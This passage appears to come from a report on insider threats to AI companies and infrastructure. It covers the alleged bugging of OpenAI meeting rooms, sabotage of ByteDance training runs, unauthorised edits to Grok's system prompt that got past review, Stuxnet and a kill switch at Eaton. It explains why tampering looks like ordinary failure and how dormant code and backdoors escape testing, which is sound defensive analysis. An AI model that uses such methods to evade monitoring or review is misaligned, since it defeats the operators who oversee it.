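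His lawyer also wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was complete. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, quotes both the motion and the response. The recordings that prosecutors described on 23 November weaken the defence's claim about trade secrets if they do contain such secrets, but they add little to the theory that he was a foreign agent.

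Magistrate Judge Alex Tse had ordered Alfozan held without bail on 19 October because he saw a significant risk that Alfozan would flee. He also found it noteworthy that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay the full bail. At a hearing in November, Judge Vince Chhabria, who had presided over Ding's trial, questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody unless prosecutors disclosed evidence that could support a more serious charge.

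Tse ordered Alfozan's release on bond on 24 November. Alfozan is to put up $500,000 of the bond and three long-standing friends are to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must wear an electronic monitor, observe a curfew and stay in northern California. He may not contact OpenAI employees, and he may see company information only as the court allows for his defence. Infobae's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026) lists these conditions and reports that his trial is set for January.

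### What his job gave him and what it did not

The case combines access that OpenAI had granted with access that it had not.

| | Access that came with the job | What he allegedly did beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Entry to the company's offices | Entered an executive conference room without authority |
| Internal assistant | Questions about company information | Used the answers to choose a room to bug |
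| Meetings | Those he attended for his work | Recorded dozens of others without telling anyone |
| Documents | Those open to an engineer in his post | Photographed a confidential term sheet, which he may or may not have had permission to see |

Only executives and their assistants could reserve the conference room, but the booking rule did not physically keep others out, and the camera later filmed Alfozan inside. His presence in the corridor would not have seemed strange, since he worked for the company. An outsider planting the same device would first have had to get into the building, and would have had more trouble returning to collect it.

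*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers want AI companies to restrict employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. Tighter restrictions might have limited what he could learn from the assistant. The conference room was already off limits to him, so that rule needed enforcing, for example with a lock that recorded each entry or more frequent searches for hidden devices.

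OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The statement does not cover the conversations that prosecutors say he took, and OpenAI made it six weeks before prosecutors described the recordings. Even if the statement is accurate, the loss could be serious, because valuable methods can leak through conversation.

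### An internal AI assistant as a means of reconnaissance

Before spies can steal something, they usually have to find out where it is and who handles it. An employee once had to do this by asking colleagues, walking around the building or searching one computer system at a time. An AI assistant connected to a company's documents, calendars and chat messages makes this much quicker, because it searches several systems and writes an answer to a question asked in ordinary language. The employee does not need to know which file contains the information, or even that such a file exists.

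Someone who combines room sizes, calendars and the names of expected visitors can work out which room is worth bugging and on which day. Each answer may be harmless on its own, and staff need to know how many people a room holds and when it is free. Permissions usually apply to one file or system at a time, so they do little to prevent someone from combining the answers. An engineer who asks the assistant where outside partners meet also doesn't have to ask a colleague, who might have wondered why the engineer wanted to know.

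How much more an insider can find with an assistant depends on the permissions it uses. One that uses the insider's own permissions can open only files he could already open, though it may find some he would never have come across. One with broader permissions could also give him material he has no right to see. The public allegations do not establish which kind OpenAI had.

Six months before the arrest, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, argued that internal models make insiders more dangerous because a malicious employee can use them as powerful tools and because the models are themselves worth stealing or sabotaging. Developers often use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and staff may have versions without the usual safety filters. The models and the employees who use them often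 have access to sensitive code and training systems.

The guide proposes that developers report on the means, motive and opportunity of potential insiders. For means, they would test how much more an internal model helps with dangerous tasks than a public one. For motive, they would describe staff vetting and past security violations. For opportunity, they would report how many people have each level of access and how developers monitor and log the use of their models.

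A test of dangerous capabilities would not have flagged Alfozan's alleged questions, because finding a meeting room requires no dangerous capability. Even the technical help with the recorder seems to have come from a product that anyone could use, which Dagens PS, citing the New York Times, identifies as Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The internal assistant was useful for reconnaissance because it could search company information, regardless of the model's capabilities. The guide's indicators of opportunity are therefore more relevant to this kind of misuse than its tests of means.

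An assistant can also help investigators, because a log of its users' questions records what they wanted to know in their own words, while a log of opened files would show only that someone looked at a calendar. Prosecutors have quoted several of Alfozan's questions. But he asked the first of these about six weeks before OpenAI found the recorder, and the company had not told Gioino's magazine, Fortune, whether any of them had triggered an alert.

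As with uploads at Google, an alert on every such question would mostly have flagged innocent staff. It is less common for someone to ask about rooms, then about executives' calendars, then about meetings with one particular government, and a reviewer who saw those questions together might have asked him to explain. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies look for such patterns. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers give regulators the details of their insider safeguards confidentially, because publishing them could help a malicious employee. This is sensible, but it leaves the public unable to check the safeguards.

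### How much of OpenAI's code staff could read

Former employees told Reuters that news of the recorder had not surprised them. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said in the Reuters report, which NDTV republished, that staff had been warning the company's leaders about security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

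Their main complaint was about the single large repository where OpenAI kept most of its code. Anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository was so dense and complicated that finding anything valuable took considerable effort, which may have deterred some thieves. AI agents can now search that much material, so the same permissions expose more than they did when the company granted them. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

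OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said that the main repository contains only part of its code, and does not contain the model weights or the critical details of its models. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Since the arrest, OpenAI has announced further work on its internal security.

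The two accounts are largely compatible, because most of the code can be in one place while the most valuable part is elsewhere. They differ mainly over how much the shared part would be worth to a competitor. Reuters' sources are anonymous and some of what they describe is in the past, while OpenAI has an interest in reassuring customers and investors. Without an independent review of who has access to what, it is difficult to say which account better describes the company today.

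Broad internal access also increases the damage that outsiders can do. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. The company said he had reached only Slack channels open to all staff, so every employee could have read the same details. In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there, the company said, reached internal systems that included the main repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

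Prosecutors do not accuse Alfozan of taking code. If the code was as open as Reuters' sources say, an engineer would have had little need for a hidden microphone to learn how OpenAI's software worked. But he would have needed one to hear negotiations with partners and governments, which prosecutors say were among the subjects he recorded.

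## Tampering by staff: ByteDance's training runs and Grok's instructions

Prosecutors have not accused Ding of damaging Google's systems or Alfozan of damaging OpenAI's. At two other AI companies, staff allegedly changed how systems worked. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sued a former intern in 2024 over interference with colleagues' training runs. In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed an unauthorised change for odd answers from its chatbot, Grok. Neither company has alleged that a foreign state or a competitor was involved.

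### What ByteDance confirmed and denied

In October 2024, posts on the messaging service WeChat claimed that an intern had sabotaged AI training at ByteDance, affecting more than 8,000 GPUs and costing the company over ten million dollars. ByteDance confirmed on 19 October that it had dismissed an intern, according to Fortune (2024). In a statement quoted in English in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*, the company accused him of having "maliciously interfered" with training for a research project in its commercial technology team. It had dismissed him in August, and had also reported him to an industry body and to his university.

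ByteDance said that the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large models, and that the figures for chips and losses were exaggerated, according to the technology news site TechNode (2024). This doesn't rule out a loss of, for example, one million dollars, which would still make the rumoured figure an exaggeration. Futurism relays an anonymous commenter's unconfirmed claim that the sabotage wasted several months of the team's research. That claim is compatible with the company's statement, because a research team can lose months of work without any effect on its company's products.

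ByteDance sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing district court that November. It demanded 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), another 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. The company alleged that he had tampered with the project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, TechNode reported. NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* describes the target as the company's infrastructure for training large language models, which goes further than ByteDance's own account.

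While the suit was pending, a paper by Tian and colleagues at ByteDance and Peking University won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Tian was the first of its five authors, according to Yicai Global. An intern doing research at this level may need much the same access to code and chips as a permanent researcher, even if he has less say in how the chips are allocated.

### The judgment and Tian's account

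The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages. Bloomberg, which had seen the ruling, reported this in October 2026, according to *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026) on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The payment is one-sixteenth of the damages ByteDance asked for. It is a poor measure of the computing time the company lost, because an award for breach of contract can depend on the contract's terms and on what the claimant can prove.

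Tian told an interviewer that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. He admitted that this was wrong but described it as a vigilante act, saying he was treating the other intern as that intern had treated others. He said he would have handled it more wisely had he known what he knows today.

His account is much narrower than ByteDance's. Stopping a program is a single act that its owner will notice, but altered code can spoil many experiments without stopping any of them. The published accounts of the ruling do not show which version the court accepted. ByteDance did not respond when Bloomberg asked about the dismissal, according to IT之家, another Chinese site that relayed the interview. Both sides seem to agree that the dispute was about computing power.

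Tian has since raised nearly $30 million for a startup that develops AI models of how the physical world behaves. He did so despite his dismissal, a lawsuit and wide publicity, so employers probably cannot rely on fear of a ruined career to deter their most talented staff.

### Why a sabotaged run can look like an ordinary failure

Training runs often fail even without sabotage. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or roughly one every three hours. It attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A research project like the one at ByteDance would normally use fewer chips and have fewer hardware faults, but its code is likely to be newer and less well tested. Researchers who are used to interruptions will usually restart from the last saved copy of the model without asking whether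 someone caused the failure.

On a shared cluster, a program called a scheduler decides whose work runs on which chips. It may stop one job to make room for a more urgent one. If an employee stops a colleague's job by hand for the same purpose, as Tian said he did, the colleague may at first see no difference.

A run that finishes with a poor result is harder to explain than one that stops. Training usually starts from random numbers and presents the data in a random order, so running the same code twice produces slightly different models. Even if a team fixes the random choices, chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and these tiny differences can grow over a long run. A disappointing score might therefore result from bad luck, a bad idea, a bug or sabotage.

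Repeating the experiment helps, but it is expensive. Suppose that a model's test score varies between honest runs with a standard deviation of one point, and that tampering lowers the average score by one point. A standard formula gives the number of runs needed with the suspect code, and again with a clean copy, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/d)²

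Here σ is the standard deviation and d is the drop in the average. With both equal to one point, n is about 16, so the team needs 32 runs in total. If tampering lowers the average by only half a point, the team needs about 126. Few teams have the computing time for that many runs to check a result they have no particular reason to suspect. They are more likely to conclude that the idea did not work and move on, and so lose a good method as well as the computing time.

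Shared code makes sabotage harder to identify. Several people may edit the same files, and a change that helps one experiment can break another. A line that slows down learning may be sabotage, a mistake or a leftover from a test.

| What the team notices | Ordinary cause | Deliberate cause | Evidence that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run stops | A failed chip, or a scheduler making room for other work | A colleague cancels it | The scheduler's record of who gave the command |
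| A run is slow | A faulty machine or a busy network | Somebody runs private work on the same chips | A list of programs running on each machine |
| A model learns badly | Poor settings, a bug or bad luck | Somebody alters shared code | Repeat runs with a verified copy of the code |
| Files disappear | A mistaken clean-up | Somebody deletes them on purpose | Command history, and messages that indicate a motive |

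A pattern of failures can be more informative than any single failure. A faulty machine affects whoever uses it. If one researcher's experiments keep failing on different machines while similar work by colleagues succeeds, the cause is more likely to be in that researcher's code, and the team can then check who has changed it. Such a pattern does not prove sabotage, since the researcher may have made a mistake.

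The same uncertainty can persist once a model is finished. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, describes "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model acquires by learning false shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker can sometimes exploit them in the same way as a planted backdoor. The report concludes that this makes the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear. It also cites the ByteDance case as a sign that even junior insiders could seriously threaten AI models, but notes that little information about the case is available.

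### Deleted data and a claim of error

Another Beijing case from 2024 involved obvious damage, and only the intention was disputed. An engineer surnamed Wang worked in a technology company's department that used AI to make short dramas. Between 23 July and 5 August, the company told the department three times to move its data to a new server cluster, after which its staff would lose permission to use the old one. Wang acknowledged the notices.

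On 3 September he logged in to the old cluster with his existing account, which still worked. He looked for his own department's folder and found nothing there. He then tried to list the AI games department's files. When the system was slow to respond, he used the highest administrator privileges to run a command to delete them all, and went home. Maintenance staff noticed only after the command had run for 17 hours and deleted 89 terabytes, including training material and models that the company had developed itself. The Hong Kong outlet 星岛头条 reported this in *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), based on information released by China's top prosecuting body.

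Wang said he had thought the data was no longer needed. His explanation had some basis, since his own department had just moved out. But prosecutors found messages in which he had agreed to let an acquaintance use the company's computing power to run a model, and they concluded that he had deleted the files to make space for it. More than a month later, he told the acquaintance that he would dare to do it again. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan. His appeal failed.

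The server's records could link the deletion to Wang's account and show when it began, but the messages were much better evidence of his motive. An insider who acts alone and tells nobody may leave no such evidence. The company had also made the damage far easier than necessary. It told Wang that his permission to use the old cluster would end, but left his account active and able to erase another department's work.

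Wang seems to have wanted free computing power more than he wanted to hurt the company. If Tian's account is accurate, he was also trying to free chips for other work. Computing power is scarce and valuable enough at AI companies that staff may damage each other's work to get it, even if they have no wish to help a rival or a foreign government.

### Two changes to Grok's prompt

Both changes were to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI places before each conversation. A few new lines in the prompt affect all conversations as soon as the service starts using them. The lines are in ordinary English, so writing them requires no knowledge of machine learning.

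In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, the social network Elon Musk owns. The reasoning Grok displayed before answering mentioned an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, replied on X that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone because they thought it would help. He said that Musk had not been involved and that the company had removed the instruction once users pointed it out. He said the episode showed the benefit of letting users see Grok's prompt.

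On this account, the employee resembles someone who breaks a rule for a reason that seems good at the time. The instruction protected the company's owner from criticism, so an employee might easily have expected approval. A security team would find no warning signs in such a person's past or mood.

The second change was harder to explain as an attempt to help. On 14 May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X posts about unrelated subjects, including baseball and television. Users shared examples within hours. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show, asked Grok whether it was true and received an answer about the "white genocide" claims. She told the Associated Press that somebody appeared to have programmed the response and made a mistake that caused it to come up far more often than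 intended.

If she was right, users discovered the change quickly because it was clumsy. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa would have reached fewer people, and many of them might have mistaken the answer for the model's usual opinion. The February change was narrower and was discovered because Grok displayed its reasoning. So the quick discovery in May does not show that users would soon notice a carefully written instruction.

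### How the change got past review

xAI issued a statement the next day. It said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account on X at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. This had violated the company's policies, and its existing review process for prompt changes had been "circumvented". The company did not name anyone or explain how the person had got round the review. It did not even state directly that the person was an employee, though it promised measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

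The word "circumvented" suggests that staff could skip the review. Companies can prevent this with a form of two-person rule, in which the live service accepts only a version that a second person has approved. This control should have taken little effort, because a system prompt is short and a reviewer would hardly need technical knowledge to question an instruction about South Africa. xAI had also already had one warning in February.

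The company also promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It said a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders notice a suspicious line before it has any obvious effect, but only if the published text matches the text the service uses, which outsiders cannot easily check.

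xAI's account warrants some caution because blaming an unauthorised change lets the company avoid responsibility for the answers, and it has released no logs or independent findings. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had made similar claims about the country, which led to speculation that the instruction reflected his wishes. No public evidence shows who wrote it or whether anyone asked for it. Grok told some users that its creators had instructed it to discuss the subject, but this is weak evidence because a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour can be made up.

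### The different explanation in July 2025

Grok caused a much larger scandal on 8 July 2025, when it posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that an update to the software that feeds posts to Grok had accidentally added old instructions to the prompt. Some of these told the bot to match the tone of the posts it was answering, which led it to repeat extremist views. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI did not blame anyone for acting without approval in this episode.

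If xAI's account is right, the July episode was a faulty release rather than an insider incident. To someone reading Grok's answers, it would still have looked much like the May one, because both times the bot suddenly started saying offensive things about a political subject. In both cases the immediate cause was text added to the prompt. The two cases differed in whether the people who made the change had permission, and an outsider cannot determine that from the answers.

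The July failure also exposed a weakness in the safeguards promised in May. If the old instructions entered through other software, a reviewer who checked only the main prompt file would not have seen them. xAI needed to check the complete text that reached the model.

### What logs and code review could establish

The alleged tampering at ByteDance went on for up to two months, whereas the May change to Grok lasted less than a day. Only a few researchers see an experiment's results, and they expect many to be disappointing. But large numbers of people read Grok's public replies, and anyone could tell that a question about baseball should not produce an answer about South Africa.

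Code review is also better suited to prompts than to training runs. A reviewer can read a new sentence in a prompt and understand roughly what it will do, but a change to training code may involve hundreds of lines, and a small numerical error among them can look like an honest choice. Most teams keep their code in a version-control system, which records who changed each line and when. Review may miss a change that somebody makes directly on the machine where the code runs, because it never enters that system. To catch such a change, a team has to compare the running software with the approved copy.

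Another defence is to rebuild the machine's software from an approved copy before each job, which discards any changes somebody has left there. Reese and colleagues describe a similar approach at Apple, whose private cloud for AI uses short-lived environments that the company continually refreshes. Rebuilding doesn't help if the approved copy already contains the malicious change, and it doesn't stop an insider from cancelling a job.

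Logs are most useful if each person has a separate account and the person under suspicion cannot alter the logs. The company can then identify who cancelled a run or changed a prompt, even if the motive is unclear. It can restore the old version and remove that person's access without knowing the motive, but it needs evidence of motive to decide whether to retrain, dismiss or report them, and to judge whether somebody else was directing them.

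The known motives in these cases are personal: a dispute over chips, a favour for an acquaintance and, in the February change to Grok, a wish to help. An insider working for a foreign intelligence service could use the same access but would have more reason to be patient, and might cause a small loss of performance that colleagues would attribute to bad luck. Public cases probably under-represent this kind of sabotage, because companies can report only the sabotage they recognise.

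## Access and code planted in advance: Natanz, Eaton and Volt Typhoon

Someone with authorised access can plant code, equipment or a spare account and leave it unused for months or years. The best-documented examples of this pre-positioning come from outside AI: the Natanz uranium enrichment plant in Iran, the corporate network of the power-management company Eaton, and the networks of American utilities. The Volt Typhoon intruders in the utilities' networks were not insiders, but they were hard to detect for much the same reason.

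### How Stuxnet worked at Natanz

Stuxnet is malware designed to damage the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at its Natanz plant. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and most experts believe the United States and Israel created it. Natanz had no connection to the internet, so somebody had to carry the malware inside, knowingly or not.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructed the attack from the code and from information about the plant. Iran's centrifuges were an obsolete design that broke constantly. Iran tolerated this because it could make centrifuges faster than they failed, and it built a protection system to keep production going. If a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the others so that engineers could replace it. Cutting off several centrifuges in the same group raised the gas pressure in the rest, so another valve released the excess gas.

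The earliest known version of Stuxnet took over the controllers that operated these valves. Each controller could manage up to 984 centrifuges. The malware was designed to raise the pressure until the rotors failed. Until the attack started, it let the plant's own control program run as usual, so the operators would have noticed nothing. Centrifuge failures would not have seemed strange to them either. They were so routine that nobody minded publishing a 2008 press photograph of Iran's president looking at control screens on which two centrifuges are marked as cut off. A later, simpler version attacked the rotors by changing their speed.

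### Who carried it in

The main claims about who carried the malware into Natanz come from the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, which reported in 2019 that an agent of the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, had entered the complex in 2007 and infected its computers. Computable, a Dutch technology publication, reported that the agent used a USB stick and that four sources in international intelligence services confirmed the Dutch role. NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) adds that Germany supplied technical details of the Siemens control systems.

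In January 2024, after a two-year investigation, de Volkskrant named the agent as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer. He worked for a heavy transport company in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. The AIVD allegedly recruited him in 2005, and one source said the malware was on a water pump he installed at Natanz, according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump*. The newspaper interviewed dozens of people, 19 of whom worked for the Dutch security services, according to Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024).

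Several parts of this account are disputed. Langner objected that a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet. His objection would be weaker if the pump came with a computerised controller or if van Sabben connected a laptop to set it up, but nobody has established either. Earlier reports described the recruit as an Iranian engineer. Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time, said he could not confirm the pump story because the information was still classified. Dutch News puts van Sabben's death two years after the sabotage of 2007, while SecurityWeek puts it two weeks after the attack.

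The Dutch government has neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Sneller* (2024), a record of written questions in the lower house, records that the interior minister, Hugo de Jonge, cited a legal duty of secrecy when MPs asked whether the AIVD had taken part. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen* (2024), he gave the same answer to questions that named van Sabben, but said that Iran's foreign ministry had asked the Netherlands about the earlier report in 2019. In Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, the cybersecurity researcher Wouter Scherpenisse warns that nobody can be certain that the AIVD actively participated. The article adds that, by de Volkskrant's own account, the agent may not have known he was planting malware.

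Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (2008) supports the idea of a Dutch operation. It quotes a story in another Dutch newspaper, De Telegraaf, about an AIVD operation to infiltrate and sabotage Iran's weapons industry, from which the service had recently recalled an agent. The story appeared two years before Stuxnet became public, so its sources could not have been tailoring their account to fit the malware. But the quoted passage refers only to the weapons industry in general, so it does not prove a link to Natanz.

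*More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) presents an alternative account without a spy, in which contractors unknowingly carried the malware past the guards and connected it to the plant's most critical systems. In either account, the carrier was an insider because the plant had let that person in.

The damage is uncertain too. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That was more than normal breakdowns would explain, even for these unreliable machines, and Stuxnet could have been the cause. In July 2025, the chairman of a US congressional hearing still said only that Stuxnet had "reportedly" destroyed 1,000 centrifuges, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026). Langner warns that the problems of 2009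 could have had a different cause. They also came about two years after van Sabben's alleged delivery, so even if Stuxnet caused them, it may have been a later version that arrived by another route.

### Davis Lu's kill switch at Eaton

The evidence about Davis Lu is much firmer because a jury heard it. Lu worked as a software developer for a company in Beachwood, Ohio, from November 2007 to October 2019. Prosecutors did not name the company, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing Cleveland.com, identifies it as Eaton, a power-management firm. After a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and system access, he began to sabotage the company's network.

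By 4 August 2019 he had introduced code that crashed servers and stopped colleagues from logging in, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*. Some of the code kept creating new tasks until a server ran out of capacity. He also deleted colleagues' profile files.

One part of Lu's code, a "kill switch", checked whether his account was still active in the company's directory, the central list of users and their permissions. If the company disabled his account, the code would lock everybody else out. He named it IsDLEnabledinAD, short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

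It went off on 9 September 2019 and affected thousands of users worldwide. The Justice Department says the company had placed Lu on leave that day and asked for his laptop. *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, from the US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio, says the company had dismissed him and disabled his credentials. Leave seems more likely, since both announcements say his employment lasted until October. On the day he had to return the laptop, Lu deleted encrypted data from it in a way that forensic software could not reverse. He had also searched online for ways to gain higher privileges, hide running programs and delete files quickly.

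The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The FBI arrested Lu in April 2021, and in March 2025 a jury convicted him of intentionally damaging protected computers. On 21 August 2025 Judge Pamela Barker sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release, with the amount of restitution to be decided later. The announcements describe damage to the company's own network and mention no harm to the electrical equipment it makes.

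Disabling a suspect's account is normally the first thing an employer does to limit the damage, but Lu wrote code that would run when his was disabled. Although the reorganisation had already reduced his access, he still had enough to plant the code. Before removing a technical employee's account, a company therefore needs to find out which programs depend on it, and ideally to disable the account in a test copy of the system first. The employee still has access during these checks, which is also a risk. A reasonable compromise is to have a second administrator supervise everything the employee does in the meantime.

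### Volt Typhoon, outsiders with valid accounts

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government says works for the Chinese state. China denies any involvement. CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and partner agencies reported in a joint advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), that the group had broken into the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations. They said it had kept its access to some of them for at least five years.

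The hackers usually got in through weaknesses in internet-facing equipment, such as routers and firewalls. They then stole administrators' login details and used those accounts and the administrative tools already installed on the victims' computers, which left little malware for antivirus software to find. They also sent their traffic through hijacked routers in homes and small offices so that it appeared to come from ordinary addresses. The agencies thought that in some cases the group had avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, so as not to trigger alerts.

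The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical services, because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. At one water utility, the hackers spent nine months moving through the network and reached a server with saved connection details for water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The advisory does not report that they shut anything down.

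Later official statements have been more optimistic. In July 2025 Kristina Walter, an NSA official, told a conference in New York that the campaign had failed in its aim of staying hidden in American networks for a long time. At the House hearing that month, Representative Eric Swalwell said that work by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was producing results against Chinese groups such as Volt Typhoon. The laboratory analyses data from CyberSentry, a voluntary programme that places CISA sensors on private companies' networks. Swalwell also said that CISA had lost about 1,000 employees. These statements can account only for intrusions that officials have found, and CyberSentry monitors only the companies that join.

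Volt Typhoon's members were outsiders, but they used stolen credentials, so their activity looked much like that of insiders to anyone monitoring the network. When an administrator's account opens a file server during working hours, the administrator may be doing her job or preparing sabotage, or someone else may be using her password.

### What an insider adds

Most obviously, an insider can provide a way into an isolated network. Volt Typhoon needed a device it could reach over the internet, and the control systems at Natanz had none. An insider can carry malware in on a laptop, a storage device or a piece of equipment. After Stuxnet, many operators put emphasis on isolated networks, which Langner takes as a sign that they had misunderstood the attack. Isolation still keeps out attackers who can't recruit or deceive anyone inside. But many of the people with regular access to isolated networks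 are contractors, whom operators need because few plants employ specialists for every machine.

Insiders also know how the plant works. Langner divides an attack like Stuxnet into three layers: the ordinary computers the malware spreads through, the industrial controllers it manipulates and the physical equipment it damages. An attacker who gets through the first layer still needs to know which valve to close and for how long. Stuxnet's creators had to know how the centrifuges were arranged, what pressure they could bear and how the protection system would respond.

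Outsiders have to steal knowledge that insiders already have. The security company Dragos investigated a Volt Typhoon intrusion that lasted more than 300 days in 2023 at a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. It found that the hackers had looked for operating procedures and data on the layout of the electricity grid. A control-room operator would have known much of this already, and would probably also know undocumented details, such as which alarm colleagues usually ignore. The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre warns that such expertise could help staff find weak points and hidden routes into a network, and considers insiders able to do far more harm than outsiders normally can.

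The person who carries malware into a facility doesn't need to understand the process it targets. If van Sabben didn't know what was on his equipment, he supplied only the access, and specialists elsewhere did the technical work. A foreign service could therefore use stolen diagrams and recruit a cleaner, a driver or a repair technician instead of the chief engineer.

The third advantage is a plausible reason to be there. An engineer installing a pump is expected to handle equipment and connect cables. Lu's job was to write software, so new code from him would not have seemed odd. Volt Typhoon had no such reason to be on the network and had to imitate employees' working hours. An insider can also often explain away a mistake and try again, while an outsider may lose access for good.

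### Why waiting defeats monitoring that looks for damage

Most operators monitor their systems for signs of trouble, such as a crash, an unusual temperature or falling output. Planted code can remain dormant without producing any of these. Lu's kill switch had apparently been in place for at least 36 days when it activated. Until then, it only had to confirm that his account was active.

Evidence is also lost during the delay. Suppose a company keeps detailed logs for 90 days and an insider's code activates 400 days after he planted it. The logs go back only to day 310, so they don't cover the planting. An intruder who stays for five years is there about twenty times as long as the company keeps such logs. By the time the damage occurs, the insider may have moved to another employer or country, and anyone who used the same system after the planting becomes a suspect.

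After an attack, a company usually restores its systems from a recent backup. If it made that backup while the planted code was dormant, restoring it also restores the code. The company needs a backup from before the code was planted, but it may not know when that was, and an older backup lacks the legitimate work done since.

Ordinary testing does not solve the problem either. Eaton's software would have passed a routine test because Lu's account would still have been active. To find the code, a tester would have had to think of disabling the account. A backdoor in an AI model is hard to find by testing for the same reason.

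Defenders therefore have to detect either the act of planting or what was planted. They can review code, compare running systems with an approved copy, and search for accounts and devices that nobody can explain. Lu's code was unusually easy to recognise because it checked for one named employee, and a reviewer who found that function would surely have asked why it was there. A more careful insider could use a date or a routine maintenance command as the trigger, which a reviewer might mistake for ordinary housekeeping.

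Stuxnet was even harder to detect, because even its effects looked like the plant's usual faults. When a system fails often, its ordinary failures can hide sabotage even after it has been triggered. Frequent interruptions in AI training provide the same cover.

### Van Buren and the meaning of "exceeds authorized access"

Much computer-crime law punishes people for entering a system without permission, so it is hard to apply to insiders, who already have permission. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, also covers anyone who "exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. It defines this as using authorised access to obtain or alter information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". For years, courts disagreed about whether this covered someone who was allowed to open a file but did so for a forbidden purpose.

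The Supreme Court settled the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. His department allowed such searches only for police work. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access. A person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to him. If he is allowed to open the database, his reason for opening it is irrelevant to this offence.

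The majority feared that the government's reading would turn millions of people into criminals for breaking workplace rules, for example by sending a personal email from a work computer. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that permission often depends on purpose, as when a valet may drive a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. Thomas's view is closer to how employers think about trust. But the majority's rule is clearer for employees, who can usually tell which files they can open but not always which purposes a long policy forbids.

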